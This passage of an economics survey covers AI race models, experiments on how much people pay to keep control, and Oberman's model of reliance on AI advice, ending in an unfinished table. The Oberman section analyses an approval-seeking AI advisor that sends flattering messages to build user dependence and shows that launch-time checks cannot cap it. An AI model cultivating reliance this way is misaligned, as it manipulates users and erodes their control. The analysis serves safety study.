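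or at 1 if this is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve a case with private information, in which each team knows only its own capability. The table applies their formulas.

| Teams | µ | Enmity e | Disaster risk, no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
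| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When µ = 4, the range of possible capability is four times the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution. Dropping precautions then rarely changes which team wins, so risk is lower.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it under private information, where only weak teams take risks and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. In that case, when µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Under public information, the danger comes from close contests, so public information is riskier than private information when capability matters a lot.

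### From safety precautions to human oversight

*Racing to the Precipice* is about safety precautions, and it can be read as a model of delegation only under further assumptions. The precaution that teams give up must be human decision-making or checking, giving it up must make them faster, and the disaster must be a loss of people's ability to steer outcomes. The first assumption could fail, since a team could also save time by skipping tests or weakening its computer security while people still make every decision. A team could also be very safe with nobody in charge, because automated systems check everything.

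In the model, a safe victory also counts as a success, even if the winning team then controls a technology that gives it power over everyone else. Most people could therefore lose influence even when the modelled risk of disaster is low.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes closer to modeling delegation. In his model, each developer chooses how much its AI may do independently. More independence makes the AI stronger against rivals, but above an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe, which could be human extinction or a severe social disruption such as AI quickly replacing most jobs. The risk depends only on the most permissive developer, so a more cautious one can loosen its restrictions up to that level without adding danger. In equilibrium, all developers choose the level set by the one that values victory most, even if most would prefer tighter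 control.

### Sharing the prize

The enmity parameter already covers a valuable second place. Suppose the winner of a successful race must give the runner-up a fixed share z of the prize. Relative to what the winner keeps, the runner-up gets z/(1 − z), so enmity becomes

e = (1 − 2z)/(1 − z).

With two teams, public information and µ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67% with no sharing to 52% if the runner-up gets a quarter, 42% if it gets a third, and zero if the shares are equal. A team that cares about its rival's success, perhaps because the two have the same investors, behaves like one that expects a share. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams.

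Private information weakens this remedy. With two teams and µ = 1, risk stays near 33% as enmity approaches zero. Each team gains little from winning, but the teams' scores are so close that a tiny cut in safety greatly raises a team's chance of winning. If enmity is exactly zero, however, there is also an equilibrium in which both teams choose full safety.

The risk of disaster also depends on how the winner shares the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a proposal for firms to commit to donating much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. In the race model with e = 1, this commitment doesn't make firms more careful if the losers place no value on the donations. By making winning less valuable, it reduces the gain from speed and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. The clause helps if the losers benefit from the donations or if they consider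 a disaster worse than losing.

Dividing the prize according to strength may not reduce the risk at all. Polborn's equations can describe either each developer's chance of winning everything or its share of a divided prize, and a developer that cares about its average payoff has the same incentives either way. The risk depends on how steeply the reward rises with a small advantage. If one of two developers allows its AI 10% more independence than the other, it expects 57% of the prize when the responsiveness parameter is 3, and 95% when it is 30. In Polborn's example, where both developers value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, the risk in the safest equilibrium is about 7% when the parameter is 3 and 42% when it is 30.

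### When a lead helps but doesn't decide the race

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets a slower lab win sometimes. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but speed also adds to a shared risk that AI fails catastrophically or escapes control. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The period in the table runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts.

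| Case | Length of period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One research share for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, prize awarded by lottery | 55 months | 12% |
| Head start half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Main case | 18 months | 75% |
| Head start twice as decisive | 15 months | 81% |

Choosing the winner by lottery removes most of the difference between racing and a common rule, but the risk is still twice as high as under the common rule because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. A smaller prize lowers the risk in much the same way as a less decisive contest. If the prize makes up a quarter of what labs stand to gain instead of half, the risk again falls to about 49%.

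Gan took the 75% input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With an input of 25%, the lottery closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. The model therefore shows how much the prize could matter under particular assumptions about danger, but it can't establish how dangerous the race is.

Mandatory precautions reduce risk less than they otherwise would because labs respond by speeding up. When every lab in Gan's model must spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. Risk falls to 54%, but the same safety spending under a common rule on speed would bring it to about 4%. If human oversight worked like safety research, requiring more of it would also lead labs to race faster.

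Earlier work on military technology supports the link between decisiveness and risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the original model by adding a parameter for decisiveness, or how reliably a performance lead brings victory. A lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time when this parameter is 2 and 99% of the time when it is 10. As the parameter grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. Higher decisiveness raises risk in most of the cases the paper examines.

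### Where the race models disagree

More competitors make the race riskier in some models and safer in others. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), when the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

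Polborn's own 2025 model gives the opposite result, with risk highest when there are two rivals. Increasing the number to five lowers the risks in his example from 7% to 4% and from 42% to 32%. Risk falls because a small advantage is less likely to win the prize in a larger field, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for each developer. This holds if developers value victory no more than they fear catastrophe. In Gan's model, by contrast, risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four, because each lab contributes a smaller share of the total danger and so takes less of it into account.

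The models also differ in how much one cautious firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly. If one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and risk falls to 57%. If all three labs adopt that pace, risk falls to 6%.

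Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two firms can restrain each other without any agreement if they can watch and respond to each other over time. Each firm earns profits throughout, so there is no single prize. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fraction x of the top development speed, and a disaster becomes possible when AI gets ahead of it. If the rate of disasters is then constant, two cutoffs determine what happens:

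(1 − x)(a − b) and (1 − x)a.

With x = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms that start level can't sustain permanent restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, restraint is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

Stronger rivalry can make restraint easier in this model. If b rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff drops to 0.25, because firms gain less from advancing together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, greater enmity never reduces the risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make competing firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may instead delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience.

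Information has different effects partly because the models differ in what becomes known. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Gan considers labs that immediately publish the research itself. No lab can then get ahead, so the labs slow to the common rule's pace.

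*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who lagged in a two-player experiment chose unsafe development more often. That fits the private-information case, in which weaker teams take more risk. But an unsafe choice raised only that player's own chance of a setback, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a danger they share with others.

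It is still an open question whether a real AI race has an all-or-nothing prize. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key question is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Merely believing that the prize is all-or-nothing may be enough to affect behaviour. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes US defense secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

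### Markets that keep a place for human-run firms

Most markets don't end when one firm gets ahead, but a lasting disadvantage can still eliminate human-run firms. In the baseline, the ratio of human-run to AI-run output is multiplied by a constant r each period. Even if r is 0.999, the human-run share of output approaches zero, although it takes about 2,200 periods to fall from 90% to 50%.

The result changes if human-run firms become more competitive as they become scarcer. Suppose that

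r = 1 + g(0.2 − h),

where h is the human-run share and g is a small positive number. When h is above 20%, r is below 1 and the share falls. At 20%, r equals 1 and the decline stops. With g = 1/7, r starts at 0.9, as in the baseline.

| Period | Human-run share, constant r = 0.9 | Human-run share with a niche |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 76% | 77% |
| 20 | 52% | 62% |
| 30 | 28% | 49% |
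| 40 | 12% | 40% |
| 50 | 4% | 34% |
| 100 | Less than 0.1% | 23% |

A smaller g slows the decline without changing where it stops. Early data may be little help in predicting the endpoint, since the two paths differ by only one percentage point after ten periods. In this equation, the niche also recovers after a shock. If the human-run share fell to 5%, r would exceed 1 and the share would climb back towards 20%. A real niche might not recover if the skilled workers had left.

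Buyers who prefer human work could create such a niche. Suppose a human-run product costs 2 more per unit than its AI-run equivalent, and the premium buyers would pay for human work is spread evenly between 0 and 2.5. A fifth would pay more than 2, so human-run firms keep 20% of the market if everyone buys the same quantity. The customers who care least leave first, which is why the decline slows. But if AI gets cheaper and the cost difference grows to 2.25, the niche shrinks to 10%, and at 2.5 it disappears.

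Fixed costs can eliminate a niche even when enough buyers want it. With the baseline's fixed cost of 100 and unit cost of 1, a human-run firm that produces 90 units pays about 2.1 per unit for oversight. At 20 units it pays 6, more than any of these buyers would accept. Human-run firms therefore become less competitive as they shrink, whereas the niche equation assumes they become more competitive. In a market 100 times larger, a single firm with the same 20% share would pay 1.05 per unit. Economies of scale in AI-run firms can also widen the price difference, unless human-run firms can rent the same AI.

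Evidence on whether buyers prefer human work is mixed. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have played better for decades, and expensive mechanical watches still sell alongside more accurate quartz ones. In these markets, human performance or craft is part of the product. But the computer-game buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed no such preference. A preference for human work protects human-run firms only if buyers can recognise that work. Otherwise, an AI-run firm can pass its products off as human-made and charge the higher price without the higher cost.

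Differentiated products can protect human-run firms even if customers don't care whether a human does the work. For example, a local adviser who knows a family's circumstances may offer something that a cheaper national service lacks. This advantage lasts only until AI can provide the same service.

Legal requirements can keep work for humans even when AI is cheaper. If the law requires a judge to decide every criminal sentence, cheaper AI sentencing takes no cases away from judges. A legislature can repeal the requirement, though, and firms can sometimes move the work to a country without one. The requirement can also become a formality if the person signs whatever the AI recommends. Official statistics would still count the activity as human-run, even though nobody meaningfully checked the decisions.

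As in the baseline, the influence a niche preserves depends on which activities it contains as well as its size. Even courts and regulators are effective only if competitors cannot override them. If the winner of an AI race gained a decisive advantage over governments, legal requirements would protect human-run activities only as long as the winner chose to obey them.

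## How much people will pay to keep control: the decision-rights experiments

Customers who prefer human work can keep human-run firms in business, but managers and owners may also want to keep decisions for themselves. The baseline represents this wish as the control premium v, with invented values of 150 and 250. Economists have measured real premiums in the laboratory, first with a person as the delegate and more recently with AI.

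### Separating a wish for control from beliefs about results

A manager who refuses to delegate may enjoy being in charge, or may expect the other person to do worse. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these reasons with a two-part experiment on students in Zurich.

In the first part, a participant acting as the principal could keep the right to choose a project or delegate it to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to make, and more effort made success more likely. The principal named the lowest agent effort at which they would delegate. At that level, the principal should find keeping control and delegating equally attractive. The principal's guess about how hard the agent would work doesn't matter, because the agent gets the right only if they meet the requirement.

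In the second part, principals saw the same two options as plain lotteries, with the same chances and payoffs but no decision attached, and stated how much certain money each was worth to them. Someone who cares only about results should value the two equally. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more, so they had required extra money to give up control. If keeping control was worth 100, they delegated only for a lottery worth about 117, so keeping control meant giving up about 14% of what delegation offered.

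In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice between betting on themselves and betting on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their stated beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise expected earnings, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

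The earlier working paper, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the design in more detail. In the main sessions, participants previewed each question for 15 seconds and estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering it correctly. They then chose whether a $20 prize would depend on their own answer or their partner's. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how the economists treated people who never clearly gave up money for control.

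Participants varied widely around this average. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule had no premium, 18 had a positive one, and 6 had a negative one, meaning they gave up money to avoid control. The 18 with a positive premium gave up $3.02 on average, more than a third of what a typical choice earned. The premium mattered mainly when the two people's chances of success seemed similar. When participants thought one person's chance was more than 20 percentage points higher, they almost always bet on that person. If AI becomes much better than people at a task, and people know it, a premium of this size would rarely change the decision.

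### When the delegate is an AI

Whether these results carry over to AI depends on why people want control. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested three motives in France and Japan: power, independence from other people, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. Someone who wants to rely on themselves has a reason to object to an AI delegate as well as a human one, whereas someone who dislikes being subject to another person's will might not mind an AI delegate.

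Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, directly compared delegation to AI with delegation to people. In experiments on hiring and forecasting, participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the delegate performed better, but they delegated more readily to the AI. This suggests that people want to keep decisions from AI, though less strongly than from another person.

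People may also prefer an arrangement that leaves them in charge over one that produces better results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested offers, one with a coach that commented on their own offers, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. Of these players, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, although groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. With the adviser and the coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's better proposals. The delegate's offers also gave players who weren't using it a 21.6% increase in earnings, so keeping control could cost other people money too. However, players may not have realised how well the delegate traded, so their preferences may reflect beliefs about results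 as well as a wish for control.

People sometimes prefer not to make a decision themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin supplements for seven children. Participants could also leave the choice to a delegate and never learn which charity received the money. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants who could delegate to an AI did so more often than those who could delegate to another participant. Hüholt and Szech found evidence that people were shifting responsibility. Participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially when the donation was real. Delegating was free, so the experiments don't measure how much people would pay to avoid the choice.

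In surveys too, people's willingness to delegate depends on the type of decision. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Respondents were more willing to automate travel and communication than physical health, mental health or professional work. Many wanted the AI to do most of a task while they kept the final say. The choices were hypothetical, and reluctance over health may reflect distrust of the AI's competence as well as a wish to decide.

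### What people hand over to chatbots

People talking to a chatbot may hand over a decision without thinking of it as delegation, whereas people in a laboratory experiment know that they are choosing whether to delegate. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it take over actions that depend on their personal values. In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human rater's.

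Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and seemed to send the AI's wording unchanged.

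Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted inconsistently with their values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. A positive rating doesn't prove that a user wanted to give up control, because the user may have enjoyed being agreed with, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The low ratings after regret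 suggest that people may value control more once they have seen the consequences of giving it up.

### The measured premium in the baseline

To apply the laboratory results to the baseline, suppose output sells for 10 per unit, so 100 units earn 1,000 per period. A premium of 8% to 15% of earnings then gives a v between 80 and 150, a range that includes Bartling and colleagues' average of about 143. Human control costs 200 in the baseline, so even a principal with a v of 150 delegates. That principal would keep control only if the cost fell by at least a quarter.

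The average principal may be a poor guide to the whole economy, though. If business owners resembled the 69 participants in the quiz experiment, about three-quarters would have no premium or a negative one and would delegate as soon as it saved money. The other quarter would have an average v of about 380 and would mostly keep control. A substantial minority of firms would therefore stay human-run, at least before competition begins, even though the average owner in the same data would delegate.

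These calculations extrapolate from $20 prizes to whole businesses. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium was larger when more money was at stake, but laboratory stakes are small. If the premium grows in proportion to earnings, firm size has the opposite effect from the one in the baseline.

| Output | Cost of human control | Fixed v of 150 | v at 8% of earnings | v at 15% of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
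| 50 | 150 | 150 (keeps control) | 40 (delegates) | 75 (delegates) |
| 100 | 200 | 150 (delegates) | 80 (delegates) | 150 (delegates) |
| 200 | 300 | 150 (delegates) | 160 (delegates) | 300 (keeps control) |
| 400 | 500 | 150 (delegates) | 320 (delegates) | 600 (keeps control) |

With a fixed premium, only small firms keep control, as in the baseline. With a premium of 15% of earnings, only firms that produce at least 200 units keep control, because each extra unit adds 1.5 to the premium and only 1 to the cost of keeping control. At 8%, each extra unit adds 0.8 to the premium, so firms of every size delegate. A premium that grows with the stakes therefore protects human control only if it grows faster than the cost. If better AI decisions were worth another 0.5 per unit, each extra unit would add 1.5 to the cost, as much as it adds to the 15% premium, and firms with that premium would also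 delegate at every size.

### A premium that fades with habit

People may care less about control as they get used to AI. Suppose the premium of the principal with v = 250 shrinks by 5% each period. It falls below 200 in the fifth period, and the principal delegates even though neither the AI nor the cost of oversight has changed. If the premium stopped falling at 210, the principal would never delegate. The outcome depends on where the premium settles, which an hour-long experiment can't measure.

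Evidence on how habit affects delegation is limited. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it, but they may have started using it because they already minded automation less. Researchers at TWI, an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, had people repeatedly choose between lotteries or let an algorithm choose for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised average winnings. People then tended to stick with their initial decision, whether or not they had delegated. This suggests that habit can either preserve or erode human control, depending on whether people delegate at the start.

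In the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This would fit a fading control premium, but the mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed. Reliance that grows with use is a separate effect, because it makes it harder for people to take a decision back even if they want to.

### A premium held by customers or voters

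If customers are the ones willing to pay extra for human control, a manager with no interest in control may still keep people in charge. At 100 units of output, oversight costs 2 per unit, so customers would have to pay 20% more than the usual price of 10, which is above the average premium in the experiments. Those experiments also measured what people will pay to make their own decisions, whereas a patient who insists on a human doctor is choosing between two delegates. Participants in both Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments and Hüholt and Szech's delegated more readily to AI than to another person, so a wish to make one's own decisions doesn't imply a willingness to pay for decisions by other people.

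Voters can keep a service under human control even when no individual would pay the full cost of doing so. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, each of whom would pay 3 a year to have people rather than AI decide on welfare claims. Human decisions cost an extra 20,000 a year. The office manager, who would pay only 150 to keep human control, delegates the decisions to AI, and no resident would cover the cost alone. But together the residents value human control at 30,000, so a tax of 2 each would fund it and leave all of them better off by their own judgement.

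How residents would vote on the tax may depend on which effects of AI they have in mind. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how officials or AI could handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Compared with descriptions of human officials, descriptions of AI's benefits raised trust in government by half a point, but also raised people's sense of losing control by about a third of a point, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. When the description added that the government could become dependent on AI, the sense of losing control rose to 5.43 and trust fell below its level for human officials.

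Demand for AI also depended on what people read. Of those who read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, while about two-thirds or more of those who read about dependency or other risks wanted it to use less. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use before the public notices the drawbacks. Voters might then place a large premium on control but express it only after the state has lost the staff who used to make the decisions. Respondents only reported feelings and opinions, however, without having to give up money or accept slower services.

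### When a preference survives competition

An owner may be willing to pay for control but unable to afford it for long. Suppose each unit costs 7 to make, and a human-run firm also spends 200 per period on oversight. At a price of 10 and an output of 100, an AI-run firm earns a profit of 300 and a human-run firm earns 100. If AI-run firms cut the price to 8 to win customers and the human-run firm matches it, their profit falls to 100 and the human-run firm loses 100 per period. An owner with v = 250 still prefers to keep control, because delegating would bring in only 200 more. But with savings of 1,000, the owner can cover the losses for only ten periods.

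Competition also favours owners who care least about control. If a quarter of output starts out human-run, as the quiz results suggest, and the ratio of human-run to AI-run output shrinks by 10% each period, as in the baseline, the human-run share falls to about 4% after 20 periods. Firms whose owners have no premium grow faster, so the average premium among people who run the economy falls even though nobody's preferences change.

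The same selection could apply to employees. According to *Who's in Charge?*, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If workers who send the AI's text unchanged are faster than those who check whether they agree with it, employers may reward the faster ones. Employees would still do the work, but it would reflect their values less and less.

Paying customers or a legal requirement can protect an owner's preference for control, as they can protect a niche. In the example, if a law made all firms pay for oversight and the price stayed at 10, the owner would keep earning 100 per period. An owner with a protected market can also stay in charge indefinitely by accepting a lower profit than AI would bring.

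Courts, tax offices and welfare agencies face little competition for the people they serve, so the preferences of officials and voters matter more there than in most markets. But officials have to make many painful decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant or refuse a family's claim, and people may be glad to hand responsibility for such decisions to AI. An official with a negative premium would delegate them even if AI saved no money, unless voters or the law required a person to decide.

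## Whether delegation can be undone: Oberman's model of reliance on advice

An official who hands a painful decision to AI may later want it back. The baseline can't show how hard taking the decision back would be, because it has no reversal cost. Delegation can become hard to undo because people rely on AI more the longer they use it, or because reversing it costs money.

Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University and the AI institute Mila, models growing reliance on AI advice in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The AI in his model can only give advice, and the person is always free to ignore it.

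### How reliance grows and fades

Reliance, ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A plain, useful answer has an η of zero, while a flattering message that encourages dependence has a positive one. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and finds them usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver can't work out the route alone, although their goals haven't changed.

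With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, reliance rises from zero to 10% after one round and 18.5% after two, and levels off at η/(η + δ), or 67%. If the advisor then gives only plain answers, reliance halves about every 14 rounds. If reliance did not fade (δ = 0), it would approach 100% and never come down.

### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can secure whatever the advisor says:

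W(ε) = the highest value the person can achieve against the worst possible messages.

Suppose a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0. Without advice, they would always choose the hard one. If 30% of their choices follow advice, the worst advisor recommends the easy task every time, so the person can guarantee only 0.7 per round. In general, if a fraction ε of their choices follow advice, they can guarantee 1 − ε.

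A kind advisor might always recommend the hard task. The person then gets the full 1 per round but can still guarantee only 0.7, because they could not fully resist if the advice changed. Oberman bases his measure of the guaranteed amount on a view in political philosophy that people are unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. He also defines a loss index that gives the advisor credit for actual help. This index is zero for the kind advisor, so a reader who cares only about results would see no loss, while one who cares about dependence would see a loss of 30%.

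### When building reliance pays

The advisor in the model tries to maximise the user's approval. A message that builds reliance gets c less approval than a useful answer, because it helps less. But users who rely on the advisor question it less and rate it higher, which adds αε to its approval every round. The advisor values approval in the next round γ times as much as approval now, so a γ close to 1 means a patient advisor.

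If reliance doesn't fade, one more reliance-building message pays when

αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c.

The left side is the extra approval in all later rounds. Starting from zero reliance, the condition holds only if γ is above

γ* = c/(αη + c).

Oberman's main theorem says that an advisor with γ at or below γ* does best by never building reliance. A more patient advisor does best by building it in every round until it reaches

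1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ),

and then giving only useful answers. As γ approaches 1, this stopping point approaches 100%.

Take α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.909. Suppose also that a reset returns reliance to zero after each session. A reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. In a 15-round session, the 14 later rounds bring in

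0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097,

which is less than the cost. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, so the message pays. The next table applies the same calculation to longer sessions.

| Rounds per session | Rounds spent building reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The advisor's incentive appears suddenly at sixteen rounds, but its effect on the user starts tiny and grows with session length.

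If reliance fades by 5% per round, the threshold rises to 0.952, so the advisor with γ = 0.95 never builds reliance, even in an endless relationship. A more patient advisor with γ = 0.99 still would build it, but reliance could not exceed 17%, compared with about 90% without fading. Near-total reliance therefore requires a patient advisor and reliance that fades much more slowly than it forms, but Oberman doesn't estimate how fast it forms or fades.

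### What a cap and a reset achieve

Some safety researchers have proposed "boxing" an AI, or letting it answer questions but not act. A developer might check at launch that users follow little of its advice. Oberman proves that such a check cannot limit the eventual loss, because a sufficiently patient advisor would exceed any given level of loss short of total. As reliance grows, each message would still pass a test that compares its effect with the user's current reliance, because no message can shift behaviour by more than that reliance.

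An influence cap, imposed from outside, keeps reliance below a fixed level. In the two-task example, a 5% cap means the person can always guarantee at least 0.95 per round. But a cap doesn't undo harm already done. Suppose that following one piece of bad advice permanently moves a person from a situation worth 1 per round to one worth 0, as when someone sells a family farm and can't buy it back. If the advisor recommends the bad step every round, a person under a 5% cap has only an 8% chance of avoiding it for 50 rounds. The advisor also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

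A memory reset instead ends the relationship before building reliance becomes worthwhile. If sessions are short enough, this removes the incentive to build reliance but doesn't limit reliance within a session. Erasing a chatbot's memory may also leave the user's habits intact, and a user who starts every session by following 60% of the advice gets little protection. A reset doesn't bring back the farm either. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad and a reset erases useful context.

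### The assumptions behind the proof

Oberman's proof that reliance never increases a person's power assumes what he calls the echo condition, which is that the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done alone. An advisor with more influence can then imitate one with less by sometimes recommending what the person was about to do anyway, so extra influence never limits the advisor. Without the condition, extra influence can limit the advisor. For example, if an advisor can only say "do B" but earns approval when the person does A, each increase in reliance works against the advisor. The condition is realistic for a chatbot, which can recommend almost anything.

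The incentive result needs different assumptions. If messages couldn't change reliance, a check at launch would be enough. If reliance didn't raise approval (α = 0), no advisor would gain by building it. If an advisor lost no approval by building reliance (c = 0), even a very impatient one would do it. c may be small, given the above-average ratings of risky Claude conversations described earlier.

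The weakest assumption may be that reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. A driver whose assistant leads them into traffic every morning would probably stop following it. The model also assumes that people who don't follow the advice ignore it completely. A real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman leaves open whether every increase in reliance would reduce the power of someone who uses advice this way. His model has only one advisor, so users can't switch to a better one.

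### When taking a decision back costs money

Besides overcoming its reliance on advice, an organisation that wants people to make decisions again may have to hire staff, rebuild records and retrain people whose skills have decayed.

In the baseline, human control costs 200 per period, so a principal delegates when its control premium v falls below 200. If reversing that delegation has a one-off cost of 1,000, then at 5% interest this is equivalent to 50 per period forever. The principal therefore takes the decision back only when v exceeds 200 + 50 = 250. When v is between 200 and 250, it keeps whatever arrangement it already has.

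| Period | v | No reversal cost | Reversal cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | Human control | Human control |
| 2 | 190 | AI | AI |
| 3 | 220 | Human control | AI |
| 4 | 260 | Human control | Human control |

In period 3, the principal values control more than it did in period 1, but AI still makes the decisions, so a temporary dip in v has had a lasting effect. Economies of scale in AI can also cause lock-in, but a reversal cost causes it even if AI never gets cheaper.

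This rule treats every change in v as permanent. A principal that expects further changes has a reason to wait before acting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this reason for development that can't be undone. Someone who builds on a wilderness can't restore it, while someone who waits can still build later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the option open as

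the average value of the best choice made after learning the facts − the value of the best choice made on averages alone.

Suppose delegation is irreversible, and v is 190 today but will move permanently to either 90 or 290 next period, with equal chances. Delegating today saves 10 now and an average of 10 in each later period, for a total value of 210, of which 200 comes from later periods. Alternatively, the principal can wait and delegate only if v falls to 90. Delegating would then save 110 per period, which is worth 2,200. Since this happens half the time, waiting is worth 1,100. The option value in Fisher's formula is 1,100 − 200 = 900, so the principal should wait, even though delegating today is better on average than never delegating. Waiting has this advantage only because it reveals whether v rises or falls.

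The argument also holds when delegation can be reversed, provided that reversal is costly enough. In the same example, waiting is better if reversal costs more than 21, because delegating a period early saves only 10 and the principal would have to reverse half the time.

Uncertainty also delays the return to human control. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays to enter or leave a market while the price changes randomly. The firm enters only when the price is well above its costs and leaves only when the price is well below them. Dixit calls the effect of this gap hysteresis and finds it significant even when the costs of entering and leaving are small. The next table applies his method to the baseline, assuming that v typically rises or falls by about 20 per period.

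| Reversal cost | Ignoring uncertainty: delegates below | Returns above | Allowing for uncertainty: delegates below | Returns above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
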